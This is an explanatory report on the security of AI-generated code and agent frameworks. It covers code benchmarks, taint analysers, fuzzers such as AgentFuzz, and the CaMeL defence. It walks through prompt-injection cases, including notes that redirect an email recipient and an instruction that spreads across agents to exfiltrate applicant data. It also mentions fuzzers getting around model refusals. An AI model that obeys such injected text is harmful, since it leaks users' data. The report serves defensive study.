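A headline could use any of these figures, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. Kadam, who also tested 13 current models, found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. The comparable figure for Fable 5.1 is 49.7%.

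| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (original 186 tasks) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

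*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a security score of 36.9%, which is one task lower. Haynes describes Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as a step forward because over 40% of their working code was secure, but the figure for Opus 5 was already 43.9%. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by solving more tasks, but its working code was about as likely to be insecure.

The ranking also depends on how Endor Labs treats memorized answers. The original fixes are public, so they may be in a model's training data. Endor Labs looks for signs that a model memorized a fix and uses a language model to judge each suspicious case. Removing the confirmed cases lowered Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, which put Fable 5.1 ahead.

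The software around the model also affects how secure its code is. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 29% for security in the Cursor editor, well above its score in Claude Code.

### Why one test shows progress and the other does not

The SusVibes scores have risen quickly while Veracode's average has stayed flat. On Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6.1% for security in February 2026, less than a sixth of Fable 5.1's score in September. The difference in trends is partly because the two tests measure different things. Veracode shows a model one function and gives no security advice. Endor Labs asks agents to follow good security practice and lets them read the whole project and run its tests.

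Reading the whole project can help an agent write more secure code. In one task from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, the original developers had made an error log available to anyone on the network. Fable 5.1 read the project's login code, worked out that this type of page bypassed the login check, and made the log require a login. Veracode had thought language models were unlikely ever to trace data through a whole application. A single success doesn't refute this, but it shows that agents can use information that Veracode's tasks leave out.

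SusVibes does not give the failure rate of ordinary AI-written code either, because it includes only tasks where a human programmer made a security mistake. Other tasks give very different results. In *SecRepoBench*, where an agent completes a partly written feature, about two thirds of the working code from some older models was secure. However, code that passes the security tests in SusVibes may still contain flaws, because passing shows only that the agent avoided one known flaw.

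### Comparison with human programmers

The original human code would score zero for security on the SusVibes tasks, because the researchers chose tasks that people had got wrong. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Fable 5.1 is better than human programmers. A proper comparison would give the same tasks to people who had not seen them before.

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues try to make the comparison fairer by giving agents 105 tasks that recreate situations in which developers introduced flaws into C and C++ programs. The tasks still leave out the situations in which developers made no mistake.

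Kadam describes several other studies. Asare and colleagues recreated situations in which people had written vulnerable code and found that GitHub Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix. Perry and colleagues found in an experiment that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. A third study compared open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, using other projects as a control. Development sped up temporarily, while warnings from static analysers rose substantially and stayed high.

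Perry and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they compared people doing the same work, but they tested an early assistant. The Cursor study examined real projects, but many analyser warnings have nothing to do with security. None of these studies shows whether a current agent writes less secure code than a competent professional.

### What instructions, analysers and reviewers change

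Asking for secure code has helped less than one might expect. In their main test, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet a general security reminder. They then tried two stronger approaches.

| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| The agent first identifies likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| The researchers name the weakness to avoid | 55.4% | 15.1% |

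Naming the exact weakness for the agent increased the number of secure solutions by only about six across 186 tasks. When the agent had to identify the risks itself, it secured some features but broke others, perhaps because it concentrated on security and missed other requirements. A newer model might use the same advice better, and a developer who can state a specific requirement, such as "only the sender and recipient may read a message", may get better results than these figures suggest.

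Developers can also give the model an analyser's warnings and ask it to correct its code, or have a second model review the work. Both require extra model calls, which could improve the result by themselves. Kadam therefore compared such techniques with simply using the same number of calls to generate several versions and keeping the one that ranked best, based partly on an analyser's findings.

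Using a model to review the code was generally no better than generating several versions. Feedback from an analyser did better only at reducing that analyser's own warnings, and a language model acting as a judge rated the resulting code lower. In a wider comparison of 66 techniques on one model, 51 did better at their main goal than a single attempt, but only one clearly beat generating several versions. Security techniques reduced analysers' warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

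Most of the review techniques were better than accepting the model's first answer. But the results also mean that fewer warnings are weak evidence of safer code, because a model can stop an analyser's warnings without removing the danger. Using models to find flaws in finished software is a separate task with its own tests.

### More code to review

Veracode estimates that AI writes roughly half of the committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, but its press release applies the figure to all committed code. Anthropic said in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

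Multiplying these shares by a benchmark's failure rate would not give the number of new vulnerabilities, because the benchmarks consist of tasks in which a security mistake is possible, while much ordinary code, such as page layout, offers little opportunity for one. Companies may also find flaws before release. But if AI lets a team write three times as much code with the same rate of flaws, reviewers will have three times as many flaws to find.

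Haynes estimates that this review could cost $7,800, compared with $672 to run Fable 5.1 on the benchmark. The estimate assumes that someone paid $100 an hour would spend half an hour checking each of the 156 working solutions to learn which 67 were secure. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, but the solutions would still need review because insecure ones also pass the functional tests.

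Reviewers can save time by starting with changes that affect logins, access rules or how the software handles text from strangers. Some checks don't require reading any code. For example, Moltbook's team could have found its main flaw before launch by using the site's public key to request another user's private messages.

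## Tools that check agent code for insecure practices

Reviewers can't read everything AI now writes, so most teams also run programs that search code for mistakes. Much of this checking is the same for agents as for other software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories about packages that work with language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. The study found no coding weakness specific to language models.

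Existing tools therefore already look for most of the dangerous operations, but they may not account for the way a model's output can carry an attacker's text to those operations.

### Tracing the hotel search from source to sink

Taint analysis follows untrusted data through a program. The analyser marks data from a source as tainted and passes the mark to anything the program builds from it. If marked data reaches a sink, the analyser reports the path. A step that makes the data safe, called a sanitiser, removes the mark. In Semantic Kernel's hotel search, the analysis would go like this:

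1. **Source.** The framework passes the city from the model's tool call to the search function. The analyser marks this argument.
2. **Propagation.** The default filter function pastes the city into a line of Python, so the analyser marks the line too.
3. **Sanitiser.** A validator inspects the line. The analyser's rules determine whether this removes the mark.
4. **Sink.** `eval()` runs the line. If the mark is still there, the analyser reports a possible code injection.

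Someone has to write rules that identify the source of untrusted data and the sanitiser that makes it safe. Rules for web applications usually treat data in web requests as the source, but an agent framework may not handle any web requests. Nothing in an ordinary Python argument shows that a model chose its value, so the analyser can trace tool arguments only if a rule names them as a source.

The validator is harder to handle, and a person has to judge whether its check is good enough. A rule that treats it as a sanitiser would miss the original flaw, because the old blocklist had gaps. A rule that ignores it would report the same path before and after Microsoft's repair, because the repaired version still runs the line after checking it.

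The same method could find Semantic Kernel's second flaw, in which the model chose where a download helper saved a file. The path became untrusted only because the function had a label that made it available to the model. A rule in line with Microsoft's advice on tool arguments could treat every argument of a labelled function as a source and any file write as a sink.

### What pattern checkers and data-flow analysers flag

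Bandit, an open-source checker for Python, looks for risky constructions such as calls to `eval()` and `exec()`. Semgrep, which supports many languages, lets developers write patterns that resemble the code they want to find. It also has a taint mode. In an example from Trail of Bits' *semgrep rule creator*, a pattern for `eval()` matches the call even when its input is fixed text, while taint mode reports the call only when its input comes from a user.

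CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, turns a program into a database that records details such as how data flows through the program. Analysts then query the database for particular weaknesses.

| Code | Pattern checker | Data-flow analyser |
|---|---|---|
| `eval()` on fixed text | Warns | Doesn't warn |
| `eval()` on text from a web request | Warns | Warns and shows the path |
| `eval()` on a tool argument | Warns | Warns only if its rules count tool arguments as a source |

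A simple pattern could therefore flag the hotel search, which a more sophisticated analyser with ordinary rules might miss. But the warning might not have helped, because Semantic Kernel's developers knew that the filter was risky and had written a validator for it. They could easily have dismissed a warning about `eval()` as already dealt with.

A tool can also give a clean report on code that contains weaknesses it doesn't cover. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used CodeQL to look for the 25 weakness types on a standard list of the most dangerous ones, and found that CodeQL covered only some of them. The researchers also gave the code to GPT-4o and told it to report only flaws it was highly confident about. Such an instruction should reduce false alarms, but it probably also causes the model to miss more flaws.

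### Whether current rules treat model output as untrusted

Ordinary taint analysis can lose track of an attacker's text when the program calls a model. The analyser can follow a user's message into the call, but it has no basis for linking that message to the model's reply unless a rule specifies the link.

Some recent rules trace data only as far as the model. GitHub (2026) added a query to CodeQL 2.26.0 that reports user input flowing into a system prompt in JavaScript and TypeScript code. The query can reveal a way to manipulate the model, but it doesn't check whether the model's reply reaches a command or database. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* also lists an experimental query for prompt injection in Python.

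AWS's *April 2026 change log* (2026) describes a Python rule for flagging unsanitised model output that reaches `eval()`, a system command, a database query or an unsafe loading function. The rule covers more than 35 patterns for these destinations, or sinks, and lists ten model providers and libraries. Semantic Kernel is not listed, so the rule might not recognise a tool argument as model output once the framework has extracted it from a reply.

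Semgrep says its rules cover prompt injection and improper handling of model output. Semgrep's *Find and fix the issues that matter in your code (SAST)* lists 27 AI security rules and another 186 that show where a company's code uses language models. The 186 rules are mainly useful for making an inventory of AI uses, since a team can't check the ones it doesn't know about.

Developers can fill gaps with their own rules. In August, GitHub (2026) extended CodeQL's custom models for JavaScript and TypeScript so that a team can define sources and sinks from a particular file's exports. A team that keeps its agent's tools in one file could use this to mark the tools' arguments as untrusted.

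*Agent Audit* (2026) presents a scanner for agent code that recognises 12 ways of labelling a Python function as a tool. It treats function arguments and some model replies as sources of untrusted data. A finding inside a tool starts with a confidence score of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function. If the scanner detects a recognised safety check, it multiplies the score by 0.20, which reduces 0.90 to 0.18.

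One of the recognised checks tests only a value's type. This works if the value must be a number, but a malicious city name is text just like a real one, so a developer who checked that the city was text would lower the score without making the search safer. The scanner's taint analysis also works within one function at a time, so it can miss a path that passes through several.

### LLMSmith: working backwards from dangerous functions

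*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), the study of 11 frameworks that Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite, was an early attempt to search agent software systematically for vulnerabilities. It presents LLMSmith, a tool that works backwards from functions that run code.

1. LLMSmith starts with a sink, such as `exec()`, and searches the framework for files that mention it.
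2. It analyses those files to find which functions call the sink.
3. It repeats the search for each caller until it reaches a function that application developers use directly.
4. The researchers check by hand whether an attacker could control what reaches the sink.

LLMSmith is fast because it searches only the relevant files. It found 51 chains of function calls in about 20 seconds, while PyCG, the general-purpose tool it builds on, found 13 and failed to finish analysing LangChain within a day. The researchers confirmed 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. Developers acknowledged 17, and 13 received CVE numbers.

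The LLMSmith paper gives two false-positive rates, 2.0% and 13.7%. The first appears to mean that one of the 51 chains was wrong. The second matches the seven chains that an attacker couldn't use to run code, for instance because Auto-GPT ran the code in a container. LLMSmith missed two of eight calls that the code made only implicitly. Its overall miss rate is unknown because nobody knew how many flaws the frameworks contained.

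The researchers then tested 51 applications that might use the vulnerable functions. A model can invent the output of code it never ran, so they asked for results that are very hard to produce without running code, such as the hash of a random string. If an application got at least two of three results right, they tried a harmless system command. They successfully attacked 17 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection.

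### AgentFuzz: writing prompts that reach a sink

LLMSmith's chains still needed manual checking. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which runs the agent to see whether a prompt can reach the dangerous function.

1. CodeQL finds the sinks and the chains of calls that lead to them.
2. A language model reads the names of the functions and classes in a chain, then writes a prompt that should make the agent use them.
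3. AgentFuzz runs the prompt. It scores how well the agent's action matches the target tool and how close the program came to the sink.
4. It chooses a promising prompt and changes it. One type of change makes the agent more likely to choose the right tool. Another alters the part of the prompt that becomes the tool's argument.
5. Once a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test instruction and monitors whether it arrives as code.

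In one agent, a document search tool passed text to `eval()` only if the text contained a certain label. An ordinary search request would reach the tool but not `eval()`. AgentFuzz can identify this condition from the code and add the label to the prompt.

The researchers tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, whose code called a sink in 828 places. It reported 34 flaws in 14 agents, and a manual review confirmed them all. Finding a flaw took about two hours on average. Without the model-written starting prompts, AgentFuzz found only 19 flaws.

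The researchers could exploit all 34 flaws. In 14 cases they had to get around the model's refusals or instructions, and in five, restrictions on the code. Some developers had relied on a prompt for protection, as in Microsoft's TaskWeaver, where the prompt included an instruction to reject requests with potential security risks. A check in TaskWeaver's code would have been more dependable.

AgentFuzz had no false alarms because it reports a flaw only after its test instruction reaches the sink. Its reported recall, the share of real flaws it found, was 97% (34 of 35 known flaws), but this figure is less certain because AgentFuzz itself had discovered almost all of those 35 flaws.

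A hand check of 83 places that AgentFuzz had cleared gives a better indication of its recall. Users could not control the data in 78 of them, effective checks protected another four, and the last was a real flaw. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among all the places it cleared, and its recall would be a little under 80%. One missed flaw is too few for a precise estimate, but 97% is probably too high.

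The missed flaw was in an agent called Devika, which stored the attacker's text during one interaction and used it in the next, much like second-order SQL injection.

On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith found ten of the flaws and produced 332 false alarms. Of the 25 flaws it missed, 16 involved sinks missing from its short list, and nine involved indirect calls it could not follow. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because LLMSmith was always meant to have a person check its results.

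### Their successors in 2026

*TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, uses static analysis and treats the model's replies as the source of untrusted data. The tool recognises 97 standard ways of calling a model and uses a language model to identify custom ones that developers have written. It then traces the replies to 236 sinks, which are operations where untrusted data could do harm. Finally, a language model discards paths that an attacker can't influence or that the program adequately checks.

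The results on known flaws depend heavily on who assembled the test.

| Test set | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 flaws in the AgentFuzz study | 10 | 34 | Not tested |
| 35 flaws in the TaintP2X study | 17 | 7 | 27 |

AgentFuzz did badly on the second set partly because it could not automatically install and run many of the applications. This is a disadvantage for scanning thousands of projects, but it matters much less to a team testing its own agent. Each tool did best in its own developers' study, so neither comparison is independent. A shared test set would help. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 flaws to test whether models can repair them, and researchers could perhaps use them to test detection too.

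He et al. also scanned 4,772 open-source projects with TaintP2X, which reported 101 paths in 75 of them, including 74 that could lead to code or command injection. Developers had confirmed seven flaws and fixed five. The other reports may be false alarms, or the developers may not have replied.

TaintP2X ignores a model's reply if the prompt is fixed in the code, because it assumes an attacker can't affect the reply. This could miss an indirect injection. For example, a program might always send the same request for today's news to a model that searches the web by itself. An attacker who controls a page the model reads could still influence the reply.

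Other successors build on AgentFuzz:

- TrustProbe, described in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), tests agents that load skills. It starts with one generated prompt for each path it examines, and reports a flaw only after confirming both that untrusted data reaches the sink and that an attacker could exploit it. Its sinks include calls to other models and to MCP tools.
- *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence, as in the attack on Semantic Kernel's sandbox.
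- AgentDoS, from *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, looks for prompts that make an agent consume excessive resources. It found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular agents.

### Scanners for MCP servers and skills

A scanner for MCP servers may need to check both the server's code and its tool descriptions, which go straight into a model's context. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) concentrates on the code, looking for paths from tool arguments to sinks and then trying to exploit them.

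*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* proposes using tool descriptions to make a model less likely to trigger a flaw. This may reduce successful attacks on an unpatched server, but it depends on the model following the description, so the server still needs to check the arguments it receives.

Skills are mostly written instructions, so they may contain little code to trace. Semgrep offers 122 rules for malicious patterns in skills, including attempts to steal credentials, run commands or remain on a computer. But an attacker can word the same instruction in many ways. The file in the Downloads attack looked like routine engineering guidelines, so it would be hard to detect with a list of patterns.

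A scan also becomes outdated if the server or skill changes after approval. An MCP client can store a hash of each tool's definition, or of every file in a skill, and ask for another review when a hash changes. This works less well for a remote server, because its owner can change the code, which the client never sees, without changing the tool definitions. The agent therefore still needs limits on what it may send to the server.

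The best evidence on the accuracy of these scanners is indirect. In the comparison by Ananto and colleagues, the scanner that gave the most warnings flagged at least 73 servers that the one with the fewest did not. If both checked for the same problems, at least one was wrong about each of those servers, but some of the difference may come from checking for different problems. Either way, a lack of warnings from one scanner is weak evidence that a server is safe.

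### Language models as code reviewers

A language model can review code without a fixed list of patterns. It can read comments, compare a function with its stated purpose and detect that a necessary check is missing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all introduced tools in 2025 that use models to find security flaws.

GitHub now combines AI models with conventional analysis. *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (GitHub, 2026) describes a reviewer that checks proposed changes in languages and formats that CodeQL doesn't cover, such as PHP and shell scripts. *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (GitHub, 2026) extends this to all the code in a project, and says the scan can find problems that rules miss even in languages CodeQL supports. Scanning the whole project helps because a harmless-looking change can expose a flaw in existing code. *GitHub scans the code your pull request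 never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how these scans fit alongside GitHub's other checks.

The AI reviewer's findings on proposed changes are advisory and can't block a change, whereas a team can require a clean CodeQL result before accepting one. Keeping the findings advisory seems sensible while the accuracy of a model's warnings is uncertain. The AI reviewer also skips changes from forks, separate copies of a project that outside contributors commonly use. This reduces the risk of a stranger hiding a prompt injection in the code under review, but it means some of the least trusted contributions don't get an AI review.

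A vendor's count of real flaws found doesn't show how much time people spent on false alarms. Suppose a review tool examines 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a flaw. It catches 18 of them but also warns about 10% of the 980 safe changes. Developers receive 116 warnings, of which only 18, or 16%, are correct. Many developers would soon start ignoring the tool, even though it detects 90% of the flaws.

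A tool's results also need to be consistent, because a team can't rely on a clean result if a second run would produce a warning. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) tested eight models on 228 pieces of code. All of them had high false-positive rates and often reported flaws that had already been fixed. Renaming a function or changing the spacing in the code could cause errors in their reasoning.

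Those results are three years old and are weak evidence of how accurate current models are, but the method is still useful. A team can give a reviewer an old flaw and its repaired version, rename some functions, and run each review several times. A good reviewer should report the flaw every time in the old version and never in the repaired one. The team should use its own unpublished flaws if possible, because a model may have memorised public ones.

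### Known vulnerabilities and leaked secrets

Dependency scanners compare the packages a program uses with databases of known vulnerabilities. They would flag an old version of LangChain Core, even if another package had installed it. They can't find a flaw before somebody reports it, and they can miss a reported flaw that has no CVE or advisory, such as the one in OpenCode's sign-in process.

Secret scanners look for passwords and keys in code. Some keys have a recognisable format, but an ordinary password may look like any other text. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) describes a model that uses the surrounding code to help identify such passwords. A secret scanner would not have solved Moltbook's problem, because its database key was meant to be public.

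### Testing what an agent does

Red-team tools attack a running agent and observe its behaviour. For example, a tool might send the agent an email with hidden instructions and check whether the agent forwards private messages. Such a test can reveal a design flaw even if every line of code is correct, but it usually can't show which line or permission to change. A code checker can identify a dangerous line without showing whether a model would ever pass an attacker's text to that line.

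Ordinary fuzzers often measure progress by how much of a program's code they have run. *VeriGrey* (2026) argues that this is a poor measure for agents, because the same code can produce completely different behaviour. For example, an agent may use the same function to call a harmless search tool and a tool that deletes files. Tests that run every line may therefore cover very little of what the agent can do.

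AgentFuzz is partly a code checker and partly a behaviour test, since it uses prompts to reach a known sink. This works well if reaching the sink is clearly wrong. It is less useful for a coding agent, which is supposed to run commands, because the tester has to decide whether the user authorised a particular command and may not be able to tell from the code alone.

### Which tools could have found the earlier flaws

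The next table shows whether these methods could find the flaws in the earlier cases. "Detectable" means ordinary rules could produce a warning, although a developer might dismiss it. "Custom rule" means somebody would have to write a rule describing a source, sink or missing check specific to the case. The marks are inferred from how the tools work, except where the table mentions a test.

Some tools don't fit into the table. A model reviewer could catch or miss any flaw visible in the files it reads. MCP and skill scanners are most relevant to the server command and the instruction file, but both kinds of scanner would probably need custom rules. Behaviour tests are the best choice for EchoLeak and the Sentry attack, provided the tester thinks to put hostile text in an email or error report.

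| Case | Pattern checker | Data-flow analyser | Prompt-writing fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel: hotel search | **Detectable:** the code calls `eval()` | **Custom rule:** tool arguments must count as a source | **Detectable:** AgentFuzz found a similar flaw in another agent's search tool |
| Semantic Kernel: download helper | **Custom rule:** find tool labels on functions that write files | **Custom rule:** follow tool arguments to file paths | **Invisible:** AgentFuzz tests Python, and this flaw was in .NET |
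| LangChain Core: saved objects | **Invisible:** the missing escaping has no line to match | **Custom rule:** connect saving with loading and require escaping | **Invisible:** AgentFuzz missed a similar two-stage flaw in Devika |
| Langflow: code validator | **Detectable:** the code calls `exec()` | **Detectable:** data from a web request reaches `exec()`, if the analyser can follow it through parsing | **Invisible:** the attacker sends code directly, without a prompt |
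| MCP clients: command that starts a server | **Custom rule:** find commands that are not fixed in the code | **Custom rule:** treat the kit's start function as a sink | **Invisible:** the command usually comes from a settings page |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak | **Invisible:** the output filter exists, and its gaps match no standard pattern | **Custom rule:** report model output that reaches a page, though not whether the filter is adequate | **Custom rule:** send the prompt by email and treat outside image requests as a sink |
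| Sentry: false error report | **Invisible:** each function works as intended | **Invisible:** a path from text to commands is normal in a coding agent | **Invisible:** reaching the command line is normal too |
| Coding agents: file in Downloads | **Custom rule:** search instruction files for installation commands, which an attacker can reword | **Invisible:** the file contains sentences, not program code | **Custom rule:** plant a file instead of sending a prompt |
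| Coding agents: Plugin4Shell | **Custom rule:** require a hash check after each plugin download | **Custom rule:** treat a plugin as untrusted until the program compares its hash | **Invisible:** the flaw occurs during installation, before any prompt |
| Moltbook: missing access rules | **Custom rule:** report tables without access rules, if their definitions are in the project | **Invisible:** the browser queries the database directly, so there is no server code to follow | **Invisible:** the attacker uses a database request, not a prompt |

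## CaMeL: an architecture that limits what injected text can do

Code analysers could not have found the flaw behind the Sentry attack. Filters and detectors alone have fared poorly against attackers who adapt to them. Willison (2025) discusses a paper on this in *Prompt injection*. Developers can instead assume that injected text will sometimes fool the model, and build the agent so that this does little damage.

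Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The model that plans the agent's actions never receives outside text, and ordinary software checks every tool call.

### Principles from 1975

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They include least privilege and complete mediation, which requires a system to check every attempt to use a resource, not just the first. AutoGen Studio violated complete mediation when its login check skipped all MCP addresses. Another principle is psychological acceptability, which means that protection should not make a system much harder to use, because people tend to switch off measures that get in their way.

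Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that agents should follow these principles too. Their proposed design, AgentSandbox, keeps the user's profile in a long-lived agent and creates a temporary agent for each task. A temporary agent booking a trip to Paris would receive only the details it needs, and any injected instruction would disappear with that agent when the task ended. A firewall with fixed rules checks the temporary agent's messages to and from other services. AgentSandbox learns from experience which data each task needs, so it may release too much, whereas CaMeL relies on fixed code for enforcement.

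### Sending Bob a document

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name and pass them to a tool without receiving their contents.

The DeepMind researchers found a weakness in this pattern, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains with their example. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the privileged model might write this program:

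```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL handles the request as follows.

1. **Plan.** The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It never receives the notes.
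2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program and makes the tool calls. It accepts only a restricted version of Python.
3. **Tag.** When the notes arrive, the interpreter attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
4. **Extract.** The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address. The interpreter stores both answers with tags showing that they depend on the notes.
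5. **Check.** Before every tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags. It allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to include an instruction to delete the user's files. The program has no step that deletes files, so the instruction can't cause a deletion. This protection comes from the dual LLM pattern.

The attacker might instead add an instruction to use a different email address. The quarantined model may then return the attacker's address, and the plain dual LLM pattern would send the document there. In CaMeL, the tag on the address shows that it came from untrusted notes. The email policy can block the call, require the user's approval, or check whether the recipient is allowed to read the document.

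The policy also affects legitimate requests. Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted notes, so the user may have to approve it unless it is already on a list of trusted contacts. Approval protects the user only if they recognise Bob's address.

An attacker could also change the document's name so that Bob receives the wrong file. The reader tags prevent this if Bob isn't allowed to read that file. If he is, CaMeL can't detect that he asked for a different one.

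### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can follow only a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but can't add a new one. CaMeL also enforces whatever policies the operator has set for tool calls.

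| What injected text might do | Result in CaMeL |
|---|---|
| Add a tool call that is not in the plan | Prevented |
| Change an argument, such as a recipient | Possible, unless a policy stops the call |
| Put false information in a summary or email | Possible, because tags record a source and not whether it is true |
| Steer the program into another branch of the plan | Possible |
| Exploit a coding flaw in a tool | Possible, if the policy lets untrusted text reach the tool |

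The last row means that Semantic Kernel's hotel search would still need its own fix even with CaMeL. When a user requested a search, a crafted city name could still reach `eval()` unless a policy refused untrusted city names.

Policies can also be wrong. For example, if a rule lets the agent email anyone inside a company, injected text could supply a dishonest employee's address, and CaMeL would leak the document to that employee because the rule allows it.

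The guarantee holds only if the privileged model's input is trustworthy. A passage that a user pastes from a malicious website, or a tool description with hidden instructions from an MCP server, could corrupt the plan itself. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest screening users' requests for suspicious phrases, but this brings back a filter that an attacker can try to evade.

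Information can also leak indirectly. If a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks how untrusted or private data affects which steps the program runs, as well as the values it copies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of these designs, finds that ordinary tags leave a gap when a plan branches on untrusted data. The strict mode is meant to close this gap, but the analysis doesn't test whether it does.

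The published software is weaker than the design in at least one respect. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues showing that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these indirect effects. The interpreter may still label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined whether the program changed it.

### Attacks with and without CaMeL

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, covering office work, Slack, banking and travel. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for groups of agents in which a coordinating agent gives work to specialists. They ran 949 attack cases for each model and setup. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

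| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers set no policies, so these results come from fixing the plan alone. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so AgentDojo can no longer show much benefit for the strongest models. But in a large public competition, attackers who adapted to a model succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model. CaMeL's advantage is that an injected instruction can't add a tool call to the plan, however persuasive it is.

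When each agent used CaMeL, every attack that succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the records from a database, a coordinating agent summarised them, and a third agent sent the message. An attacker had put an instruction in the database.

The instruction could not change the plans of the first two agents. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted. That model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Lupinacci and colleagues had exploited the same kind of trust between agents in 2025.

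Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by dividing each request into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if they depend on any tool's output. The data keeps its tags and never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model directly. The method covers groups in which each agent takes requests from a single parent, but not yet agents that share a memory or exchange messages freely.

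### Lost tasks, extra model calls and approvals

The revised CaMeL paper reports that the design completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller cite an earlier figure of 67%.

CaMeL reduced task completion more on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending CaMeL across agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two.

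Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before it received any data. For example, a tool's result might show that the task needs another step, which an ordinary agent could add but CaMeL can't. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program treated as data for the requested dates.

The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added it to the tool descriptions. A developer would have to do this once for each tool.

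Tallam and Miller say that using two models effectively doubles the number of model calls, and estimate that checking ten emails could add more than ten seconds. They base this estimate on GPT-4's response times, so it is a poor guide to delays with current models. The number of extra calls depends on how much untrusted text the program reads. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the privileged one. It might even run on the user's computer, which would keep private documents from the privileged model's supplier.

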